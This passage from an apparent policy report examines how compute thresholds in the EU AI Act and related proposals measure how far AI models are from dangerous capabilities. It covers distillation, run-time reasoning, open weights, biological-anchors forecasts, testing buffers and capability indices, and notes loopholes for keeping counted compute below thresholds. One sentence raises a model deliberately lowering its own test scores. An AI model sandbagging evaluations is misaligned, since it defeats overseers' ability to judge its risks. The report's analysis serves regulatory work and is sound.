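No current rule appears to add the teacher model's training compute to the student's. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this is small compared with the compute used to train the teacher. Generating 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the model's pre-training compute.

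Erben and colleagues would count even less in some cases. They include the teacher's computation when it supplies the student with detailed probabilities during training, but exclude it when the teacher writes text that developers could reuse for other models. They admit that the exclusion conflicts with the recital, but they make it because it's difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, and harder still to tell which model wrote it.

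Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. Regulators could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher, or they could lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first remedy would cover even a tiny translation program that learned from a large model. The second would be too strict for most students that surpass their teachers, since they save less than a factor of ten in training compute. Both would require regulators to know that the developer had used a teacher.

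### Model expansion

A developer can add new parameters to a trained model and continue training it. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image-recognition model, and the best result for a language model in the same study was about 60%.

They think the AI Act would probably count training both before and after a model is expanded. Even so, the total may be below the threshold when a similar model trained from scratch would be above it. They suggest halving the thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24, or lowering them to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest reductions in training compute.

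There is little reason to single out expansion. A saving of 76% is a factor of about four, and several estimates of algorithmic progress imply a gain of that size in less than a year. Expansion also still requires a large training run, so it shortens the distance from an existing model to dangerous capability much less than fine-tuning that uses little compute can.

Erben and colleagues discuss a related case in which a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They would count only the compute of the largest component, so the total would be 10^25, not 10^26. They accept that developers could use this method to hide compute, but have seen no evidence that any do.

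### Longer reasoning at run time

A finished model can also do better by using more compute per answer, either by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and selecting the best. This adds no training compute, so if it is enough to produce a dangerous capability, the remaining training effort is zero.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual run-time compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit usually levels off beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1 million times the usual run-time compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These figures are based on a 2023 analysis, which predates today's reasoning models.

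Generating many answers and selecting the best only helps if there is a way to identify the best one. A computer can test code by running it, but a novice with 1,000 laboratory protocols can't easily tell which one is right. Generating many answers therefore probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

The AI Act doesn't appear to count run-time compute, and neither did Biden's order. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert it into training compute and add it to the total. If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and used 1,000 times the usual compute for each request, they would treat it as trained with about 10^26 FLOP.

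The paper acknowledges that developers may not want to exploit this gap, because every request would then take more compute. By its figures, the training compute saved in that example equals the extra run-time compute of about a trillion requests. That might discourage a company with a very popular product, but an attacker who needs one successful attack would never make nearly that many requests.

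A more basic problem with the proposal is that run-time compute isn't a fixed property of a model. One user may use a thousand times as much compute on a question as another, and the developer may not know about either. Erben and colleagues leave run-time compute out for this reason, except when developers use run-time techniques during training. This is sensible for a rule that applies to developers, but even a perfect count of training compute can't show what someone could achieve by running the model for longer.

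### Which further training the European rules count

The AI Act's "cumulative" total leaves many details open. Erben and colleagues, whose study advises the Commission but doesn't bind it, propose counting a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training material that depends on the model's current state?

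This test includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the attempts a model generates while learning. It excludes failed experiments and reusable synthetic data. Developers could leave smaller operations out of their detailed accounts if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the authorities ask for them. The 20% matches the uncertainty that remains after averaging two estimates of a model's compute.

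A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. The Act doesn't specify who is then responsible, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

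The test doesn't apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any further training by that provider, however large, belongs to the same model's lifecycle.

The table shows how much the rules differ for the model mentioned earlier, which had 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, if it then receives either 2 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. It applies each proposal to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including the 15% rule, which Pistillo and Villalobos designed for the American threshold.

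| | 2 × 10^24 FLOP added | 4 × 10^24 FLOP added |
|---|---|---|
| New total | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Addition as a share of the original compute | 22% | 44% |
| Addition as a share of the new total | 18% | 31% |
| AI Act, cumulative count | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |
| Heim and Koessler, pre-training only | Below | Below |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% rule | Above | Above |
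| Erben and colleagues, with the 20% exemption | Below, if the developer leaves the addition out | Above |
| One-third test, if another company does the work | Company isn't a provider | Company becomes a provider |
| American threshold of 10^26 | Below | Below |

The Act presumes systemic risk if the original developer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP before release, but nobody seems to have the corresponding duties if another company adds the same amount afterwards. This is because the original model is below 10^25 FLOP and the modification uses less than a third of the original compute. Only a separate decision by the Commission could then classify the new model as having systemic risk.

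Crossing the one-third line may not change much either. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances and limits the modifier's duties to documenting the modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, however, a company that crosses the line by modifying a model that already poses systemic risk must meet all the duties for such models.

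The test also allows the most added compute for the models that are likely to be closest to danger. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing about $23 million at Heim and Koessler's price, without becoming a provider. The test could miss a series of modifications too. If three companies in turn each added 25% to the compute behind the model they received, the original 9 × 10^24 FLOP would grow to about 1.8 × 10^25, yet none would have added a third. The 15% rule avoids this problem by adding successive rounds together.

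None of these counts measures how much the extra training improves the model. If the reinforcement learning had a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 20, the 9 × 10^24 model would perform on the relevant tasks like a model trained without it on 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, yet counting the reinforcement learning raises the official total by only 22%. Including post-training closes a loophole, but it doesn't make the total a much better measure of capability.

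### When the weights are public

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the values of its parameters), anyone can download the model and continue its training. The original developer has already done the training counted in S, so anyone else who wants a dangerous capability only has to do the training counted in F.

Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's price for compute if it took 1% as much compute as the original training, and $700 if it took 0.01%. Whoever modifies the model also needs suitable data and expertise, which may be harder to obtain than the compute.

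A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, refuse requests to fine-tune the model for suspicious purposes, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things for the copies that others hold. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He considers it an unsolved problem to confirm that someone has deleted every copy.

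A legal test for modifiers offers little protection here, because someone planning an attack won't notify the Commission. The decision to publish is probably the last point where a regulator can have much influence. A developer would also need to allow for better post-training methods, since F may be large on the day of release and small two years later.

One way to estimate how soon a capability will become widely available is to measure how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag in cyber skills were six months, for example, the weights of a model as capable as Astra would be public around March 2027, and if it were a year, around September 2027. But the lag between finished models can overstate the time left, because someone may be able to close the gap sooner by fine-tuning a model that is already public.

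### Whether a model that could become dangerous already counts as dangerous

Barnett takes account of such modifications in his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" AI. A system meets it if any of these is true:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it to cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it to help develop a system that causes such harm.

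It makes sense to include modifications because a developer that publishes weights also makes available whatever others can turn them into with little effort. A definition limited to what the model can do at release would miss Model A from the first section, which needs only 1% more training before it can carry out a cyberattack.

Taken literally, however, the definition covers far too many models. With unlimited compute, someone could turn almost any model into a dangerous one, if necessary by retraining all its parameters and adding more. Even Model B would count as dangerous, although training it further saves nothing over starting again. The fourth condition is broader still because it combines two uncertain steps. A modest coding assistant might meet it if further training could turn it into a useful research tool.

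Barnett doesn't seem to intend such a broad reading. His plan would let people keep running existing AI systems because he thinks they aren't catastrophically dangerous. That makes sense only if he assumes some limit on how much the systems are modified. He doesn't define that limit, just as Biden's order doesn't define "easily".

A workable version would need a limit on F. For instance, a model could count as dangerous if someone could give it the capability with less than 10^24 FLOP, using published methods. Model A needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP and would count, while Model B needs 2 × 10^25 and would not. A regulator might choose a lower limit for a private model, since the developer controls who can modify it and can reassess it as methods improve. A higher limit for public weights would leave a margin for better methods and determined users. The hardest part would still be estimating F for a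 capability the model doesn't yet have.

Barnett has reason to prefer a broad definition, because he wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development and thinks they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. If a dangerous model can't be recalled, wrongly permitting one could do far more harm than wrongly prohibiting a harmless one. That argument supports a generous margin, but the definition still needs a limit, because a rule that classed nearly every model as dangerous wouldn't help a regulator decide which to stop.

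### Whether enhancements can replace pre-training

Heim and Koessler expect post-training improvements to continue, but think these are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations and match one with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. They add that some enhancements work better on larger models. If so, improvements that help a small model will help a large one at least as much, and the large model will stay ahead.

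The evidence since 2024 partly supports them. A 5- to 20-fold gain is 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the estimate for early reasoning models, about 10-fold, is one. These gains are large but smaller than several generations of scaling. GPT-5 appears to have outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which shows that post-training can change which of two models performs better, but not that it can make up for a hundredfold difference in compute.

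Run-time reasoning is a more serious challenge to their view. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right that it can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, that view fails in those areas, at least for users willing to pay for enormous amounts of computation. Coding is also closer to cyberattacks than most other measured skills. But the figures are old and uncertain, and they describe success on benchmarks rather than in long attacks against defended networks.

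Heim and Koessler's argument that larger models will stay ahead suits a threshold meant to identify the most capable models of the day. It is less useful for a rule aimed at a specific danger, since the skill needed to carry out a particular cyberattack doesn't rise as models improve. A model with public weights could be just short of that skill at release, and a tenfold gain from later methods could then make it dangerous, even if it was far behind the frontier by then.

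## Measuring the distance in compute

Some models may be one small round of fine-tuning away from a dangerous capability. Others would need a much larger training run to reach it, and for those it seems natural to state the distance in compute. Forecasters did this first, to predict when developers could afford to train very powerful AI. Developers then wrote multiples of compute into their safety policies, and a few people have proposed similar rules for governments.

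These distances are usually ratios. If a capability requires 10^29 FLOP and the largest run so far took 10^26, the gap is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. At that distance, continuing to train the existing model would save almost no compute compared with starting from scratch, so the gap measures how large a future run must be. As the ratio approaches one, it becomes a worse measure of how much more training an existing model needs.

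### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. She meant a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from the dangers the laws address and is probably harder to reach, since a model could help a novice make a biological weapon without being able to transform the economy.

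Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and she asked how much computation went into producing it. One answer is the amount a single brain performs from birth to age 32, and another is the amount all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. She estimates that those nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second, which is more than the entire training run of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

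She gave most weight to estimates that combine the brain with what researchers know about neural networks. For these, she assumed a model that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person would in one second. Cotra assumed 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The effective horizon is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is short for predicting the next word, but could be months for a skill that people need months to learn.

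A commenter on Cotra's later post, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), gives the report's median as 22 trillion data points. With that figure, the estimate is 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP for a horizon of one second, 7.9 × 10^32 for one hour, and 6.9 × 10^36 for one year. The horizon alone changes the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

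The table lists her six anchors with her weights and the medians from an Epoch AI summary. The last column shows how far each median is above 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, for a developer using 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis | Median, in FLOP | Weight | Orders of magnitude above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% | 6 |
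| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 7 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 8.5 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% | 11 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 15 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Better methods have since reduced all the gaps. If they cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, six years of progress would lower the lifetime estimate to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, between the European and American thresholds. The evolution estimate would still be 12 orders of magnitude above the American threshold.

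Cotra also lowered the probabilities at the low end of each estimate. She gave almost no chance to anything below 10^23 FLOP, AlphaStar's training compute, and reduced the probability of everything from there up to 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes both legal thresholds. If a transformative model needed so little compute, she reasoned, some company would probably have trained one already and made a fortune. This argument applies less well to dangerous capabilities, because companies have little reason to find out how little compute it takes to train a model that helps people build weapons.

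To estimate dates, she compared the required compute with what a developer could afford each year. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that efficiency doubles every two to three years and that the price of compute halves about every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She put the chance that a transformative model is affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

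By 2022 Cotra expected it much sooner. Comments on her update give the new probabilities as 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was a change in the target. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research work, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. That lowered both the model size and the horizon she thought necessary. A regulator's estimate of the remaining compute would also change if the regulator changed its definition of a dangerous cyberattack.

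Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 how to reach a given loss with less compute. In Cotra's framework, however, this discovery raised the estimate of required compute, because she had fixed the model's size by analogy with the brain, and the new scaling law called for more data at that size. One commenter objected that the old training method still works, so a better one can only reduce the compute required. The objection is right if "required compute" means the minimum that would suffice, but Cotra's formula estimates how much one particular kind of training run would take.

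### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Tom Davidson, first author of the study that introduced compute-equivalent gain, extended Cotra's work in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He expresses everything in effective compute. In his example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, an improvement of only about 1.6x a year.

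Davidson measures the distance between two levels of capability. At the lower level, AI can readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2022. At the upper level, artificial general intelligence (AGI), it can perform all of them. The "effective FLOP gap" is the ratio between the amounts of effective compute needed for the two levels. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. He estimates the levels in between by interpolation. The main argument for a larger gap is that the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI is much better suited to some than to others.

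In the decade before Davidson wrote, the compute in the largest training runs grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added the equivalent of about another 0.4. At this combined rate of one order of magnitude a year, the gap would take four years to cross. But AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can also help design chips and improve algorithms, which shortens the time. According to the essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts about three years with this feedback included, and significantly superhuman AI within another year.

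A distance between two capabilities is closer to what a regulator needs than a distance from an arbitrary FLOP count. Someone could in principle estimate a similar ratio for cyberattacks, between a model that completes the first few steps alone and one that completes the whole attack. No such estimate appears to exist, and it would depend, as Davidson's does, on how much compute the full capability requires, which is unknown. If AGI takes far less compute than he supposed, the models of 2023 were already closer to it, and the gap from 20% to 100% is probably smaller too.

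### How quickly a gap closes

The time it takes to close a gap depends on its size and on two growth rates:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(growth in training compute × growth in efficiency)

Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, and the gap closes in about 2.6 years. If efficiency instead grows 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year, and the gap closes in about 2.0 years.

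Doubling the estimate of yearly efficiency gains therefore brings the date forward by only about six months. Errors in the size of the gap can shift it much more. At growth of 15x a year, each extra order of magnitude adds about ten months, so the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors correspond to about 11 years.

The formula predicts when the largest training run could reach the capability. It doesn't apply to someone who plans to fine-tune a particular model, who might get there in a few days. It also doesn't guarantee that the largest run will succeed, since its developer might use the wrong data. Growth in training compute depends on companies spending more each year, which they can't do indefinitely.

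### How the forecasts have held up

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecasts with later data, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year, according to Epoch AI data. A thousandfold gap would take 5.4 years to close at the first rate and 2.9 years at the second.

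Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the growth in training time, but their biggest error was assuming algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the data showed about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She then lowered the rate further, because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score but not on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI, compared with Davidson's original median of 2043.

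The essay treats this as a qualified success, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that still looks reasonable. That seems fair for the growth rates. But the required compute, which matters most for estimating how far away dangerous capability is, has had no comparable test. The essay's view that Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go is an impression rather than a measurement. Nobody can check the anchors properly until someone trains a transformative model.

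Critics attacked the anchors from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, distrusted them and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. According to the essay, no such approach has appeared. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly criticized the assumption that computer chips would keep improving, but also argued that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, which turned out to be correct. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that are uncertain and change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimate of required compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

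Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful. Cotra argued for an upper bound, putting the chance that the evolution anchor or less compute would be enough at about 90%. A compute threshold needs a lower bound, an amount of compute below which a capability is out of reach. The anchors offer little help with that, because Cotra cut off the low end by pointing out that nobody had yet succeeded with so little compute.

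### Testing intervals and safety buffers

More immediately, developers need to know how much further they can train a model before testing it again. Heim and Koessler note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed to design the tests with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, so that a model would trigger a warning before it reached the dangerous capability.

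The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model passes its tests because it is just over 6x short of the capability. The next tests come after a fourfold increase in compute, when the model is still about 1.5x short, and they should produce a warning. If the interval were also 6x, the model could reach the capability just as the next tests took place.

The remaining factor of 1.5 may be covered quickly. If the industry's effective compute grows 15x a year, a 1.5-fold increase takes about eight weeks on average. A single training run can take less time, since a 90-day run at constant speed increases its total compute 1.5-fold in the last 30 days.

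| Policy | Tests due after | Time for that increase at 15x a year | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 6 months | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x effective compute | 3 months | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute | 8 months | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute in risk-relevant domains | 6 months | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

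The OpenAI and Google DeepMind figures come from the first versions of their frameworks, and Google DeepMind presented its figure as an aim. Both companies seem to have dropped the fixed multiples in their 2025 revisions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is a complete rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. A multiple written into law would be harder to correct than one in a policy that a company can revise this often.

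These buffers are the closest thing in use so far to a measure of remaining effort. A warning under Anthropic's original policy would mean, in effect, that a model with the dangerous capability would need no more than six times the effective compute. But the company couldn't have confirmed that figure without knowing how much compute the capability requires, or at least how its early signs grow with compute. Some abilities might show no early signs, and be absent from one model but well developed in another trained with four times as much compute.

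Post-training improvements could also use up the buffer. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, which is about as large as the 6x buffer or larger, so one good new technique could use up the whole margin without another training run. The time-based triggers help if testers use the best available techniques. Heim and Koessler's suggested buffer of about 10x is somewhat safer, but it would also be too small for the largest gains they cite.

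### Measuring from a model known to be safe

A regulator that doesn't know how far models are from dangerous capability could instead measure how far a new model goes beyond those already shown to be harmless. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes this option in an appendix. The paper makes no firm recommendation, because nobody had a reliable way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. Its simplest option is a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, the number Biden's order adopted a few months later.

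The alternative starts from the most capable models that tests have shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Any model expected to perform worse than these is presumably safe too, so the rules would apply only to models expected to perform better. The range of exempt models would grow as developers trained and tested more models. Similarly, the suggested practices for developers include avoiding large jumps in capability and using the most compute-intensive model known to be safe as a reference point, with an allowance for better algorithms.

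This has a clear advantage over the forecasts because it relies on models that exist. If a developer had thoroughly tested a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and found it harmless, the regulator could stop worrying about similar models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without guessing whether danger begins at 10^27 or 10^30.

It is hard to predict which new models will perform worse than one already found safe. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model can be behind another in compute and data but ahead in its algorithm, so any difference between two models might be enough to make one of them risky. A regulator would have to separate trivial changes from important ones, using information that companies guard closely. For example, a comparison based on raw compute would probably have exempted GPT-5 if testers had found GPT-4.5 safe, although GPT-5 was the more capable model.

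The starting point is also uncertain. Heim and Koessler stress how hard it is to prove that a model lacks a capability, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change the answer, and a developer or even the model itself might deliberately lower the test scores. If better fine-tuning methods make the reference model dangerous two years after it was found safe, every exemption based on comparison with it becomes doubtful too.

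Anderljung and colleagues also suggest some minimal requirements on releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold, which comes close to regulating by remaining effort. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, these requirements would begin at 10^25 or 10^24. Otherwise, a developer could publish the weights of a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until the total exceeded the threshold.

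The further training needed to reach the threshold can be calculated exactly. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs another 9 × 10^25, which would cost about $63 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 needs only 10^25 more, or about $7 million. But these figures measure only the distance to a legal threshold, and someone might be able to give the first model a dangerous skill for $70,000 while staying far below it.

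### Counting a model's whole history

A proposal on an online forum would set two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would have to supervise the training run. They would test for dangerous capabilities at several points, with a fixed share of the run's compute reserved for these tests, and could pause the run if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. Above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, training would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety case convincing and every country in the agreement consented.

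The gap between the two thresholds works like a safety buffer, except that outside inspectors monitor the model during that part of training. If the Frontier threshold were 10^26 and the Horizon threshold 10^27, inspectors would monitor the model while its training compute grew tenfold. If testing were required only after training, a dangerous model would already exist, and someone could steal it before the results were in.

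The proposal also counts far more compute than any current law. It would include every computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. That covers any base model it was fine-tuned from, any model that wrote some of its training data, and the models behind those. For example, if a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on text written by Llama 3.1 405B, the AI Act would count little more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The proposal would add the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama, for a total of about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about four times the European threshold.

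This way of counting is right for a comparison with required compute, which includes the training of any teacher model. But it would give a tiny program trained on a few thousand of Llama's sentences almost the same total as Llama. And since much of the recent text on the internet comes from language models, a developer who used any of it might have to add up the training compute of most leading models. The proposal exempts data that provably existed before September 2021, but few developers would find this sufficient.

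The proposal would weight each FLOP by the precision of the arithmetic, because a multiplication with 4-bit numbers contributes less to training than one with 16-bit numbers. It would count a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 "standard FLOP" and a 16-bit one as 1.2, whereas current laws count them equally.

### Raw or effective compute

All these measures must use either raw compute, which is the number of operations a developer performed, or effective compute, which adjusts that number for better methods. The companies chose effective compute for their testing policies, while governments chose raw compute for their laws.

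Supporters of raw compute argue that it has a definite value. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at nearly the same total, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Supporters of effective compute reply that a threshold should be tied as closely as possible to risk, and that a definite number isn't much use if it measures the wrong thing. They point out that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same raw total can differ enormously in capability.

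Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. It has to refer to some measure of performance, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Loss is smooth and fairly easy to measure, but effective compute based on loss tracks risk no better than training compute does. Benchmarks are closer to what matters, but scores can jump suddenly, and companies can game them. It is also unclear whether to measure before or after fine-tuning, and which prompting techniques to allow.

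The assumed rate of efficiency improvement can determine whether a law covers a model. Suppose a law set its threshold at 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP by 2024 standards, and a developer trained a model in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 raw FLOP. If efficiency improved 3x a year, the effective total would be 1.8 × 10^26 and the model would be exempt. If it improved 6x a year, the total would be 7.2 × 10^26 and the law would apply. Both rates come from serious research, and the developer would prefer the lower one.

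There are also practical objections to using effective compute. A developer can plan raw compute before training but can only forecast effective compute, because it depends on how well the finished model performs. If a company published both figures, anyone could divide one by the other to learn how efficient its methods are, which is a trade secret. Heim and Koessler worry that this would intensify competition. They compare a future standard, calculated from an agreed basket of benchmarks, to GDP per capita. Until such a standard exists, they think effective compute is best suited to a company's internal decisions.

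Raw compute suits laws because a law needs a trigger that a company can't easily dispute. Effective compute suits a developer deciding when to pause and test, who can accept a rough estimate and test more often if it turns out to be wrong. But neither unit predicts sudden jumps in capability. Multiplying by an efficiency factor improves the comparison between models from different years, but it doesn't show which capabilities a model will have at 10^26 or 10^28 effective FLOP.

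### Measuring a distance nobody has covered

Nobody can observe how much compute a capability requires before some model has it, so every measure of the distance needs a substitute for that figure. Cotra used an analogy, the companies relied on an assumption about early warning signs, and Anderljung and colleagues used the nearest model known to be safe. The forum proposal leaves its two numbers to negotiation.

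This may explain why no one appears to have explicitly proposed regulating models by their remaining training effort. A law that applied to every model within, say, 10^24 FLOP of a dangerous capability would target dangerous models much better than one that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But a company could always claim that its model was further away, and the regulator would have no figure with which to dispute the claim.

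Regulators could partly test such a claim by giving a team of experts the model and a budget of 10^24 FLOP for further training, and seeing whether the team can produce the capability. If it succeeds, the remaining effort is at most 10^24 FLOP, and the law applies. If it fails, the remaining effort could still be that low, because the team may have chosen the wrong data or missed a technique that someone publishes a year later. A successful test would also create the dangerous model that the law is supposed to prevent, so regulators would need to guard it as closely as any developer would.

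## Measuring the distance in capability

An evaluator can test current models to estimate how far they are from a dangerous capability and how fast they are improving, instead of estimating the compute needed to reach it. This requires a scale, a point on the scale where danger begins, and a rate of progress. None of the measures in use establishes all three reliably.

### Tests against a named level

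The most direct approach is to describe a dangerous level of capability in words and test whether a model has reached it, as OpenAI did when it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a way to choose the level. A company or regulator starts with the risk it will accept. For example, it might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. It then works out how a model could contribute to such an attack and sets the danger line at the capability that would push the risk over the limit.

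Aviation in the United States has a limit of this kind: failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk far less reliable than those in aviation, so they would use such limits to inform the danger line but not to determine it. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety for the same reason.

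A named capability level sets a clear line but gives little indication of how far below it a model is. A model that fails at the start of an attack and one that fails just before the end are both below the level, so a regulator who sees only the classification can't tell them apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index has the opposite problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed in their *Rosetta Stone* study. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. The values are those that best reproduce the known scores under this formula:

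expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both tests. This method also lets it add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

Epoch AI's capability scale uses arbitrary units, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 has about 126 points and Astra, in September 2026, has 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a forecaster could say that a model with 177 points will probably come eight or nine months after Astra's release.

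Nobody has shown what a model with 177 points could do to a computer network, and there is no agreed way to convert points into harm. OpenAI classified Astra, which scored 167, as Critical, but that score may not be a reliable danger line for cyberattacks. Another model might reach 167 mainly by doing well at mathematics, and a specialised hacking model might be dangerous with a much lower score.

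Converting index points into training compute is also uncertain. A gain of 0.5 on the original *Rosetta Stone* scale equals about nine months of recent progress. A developer who kept the same methods would need about 20 times the compute to achieve that gain, based on the average effect of compute in the three Llama families. The estimate is about 10 times using the Llama 2 family alone, and about 150 times using Llama 3.1. So even if a regulator knew exactly how far a model was from dangerous capability on the index, the estimate of the remaining compute could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

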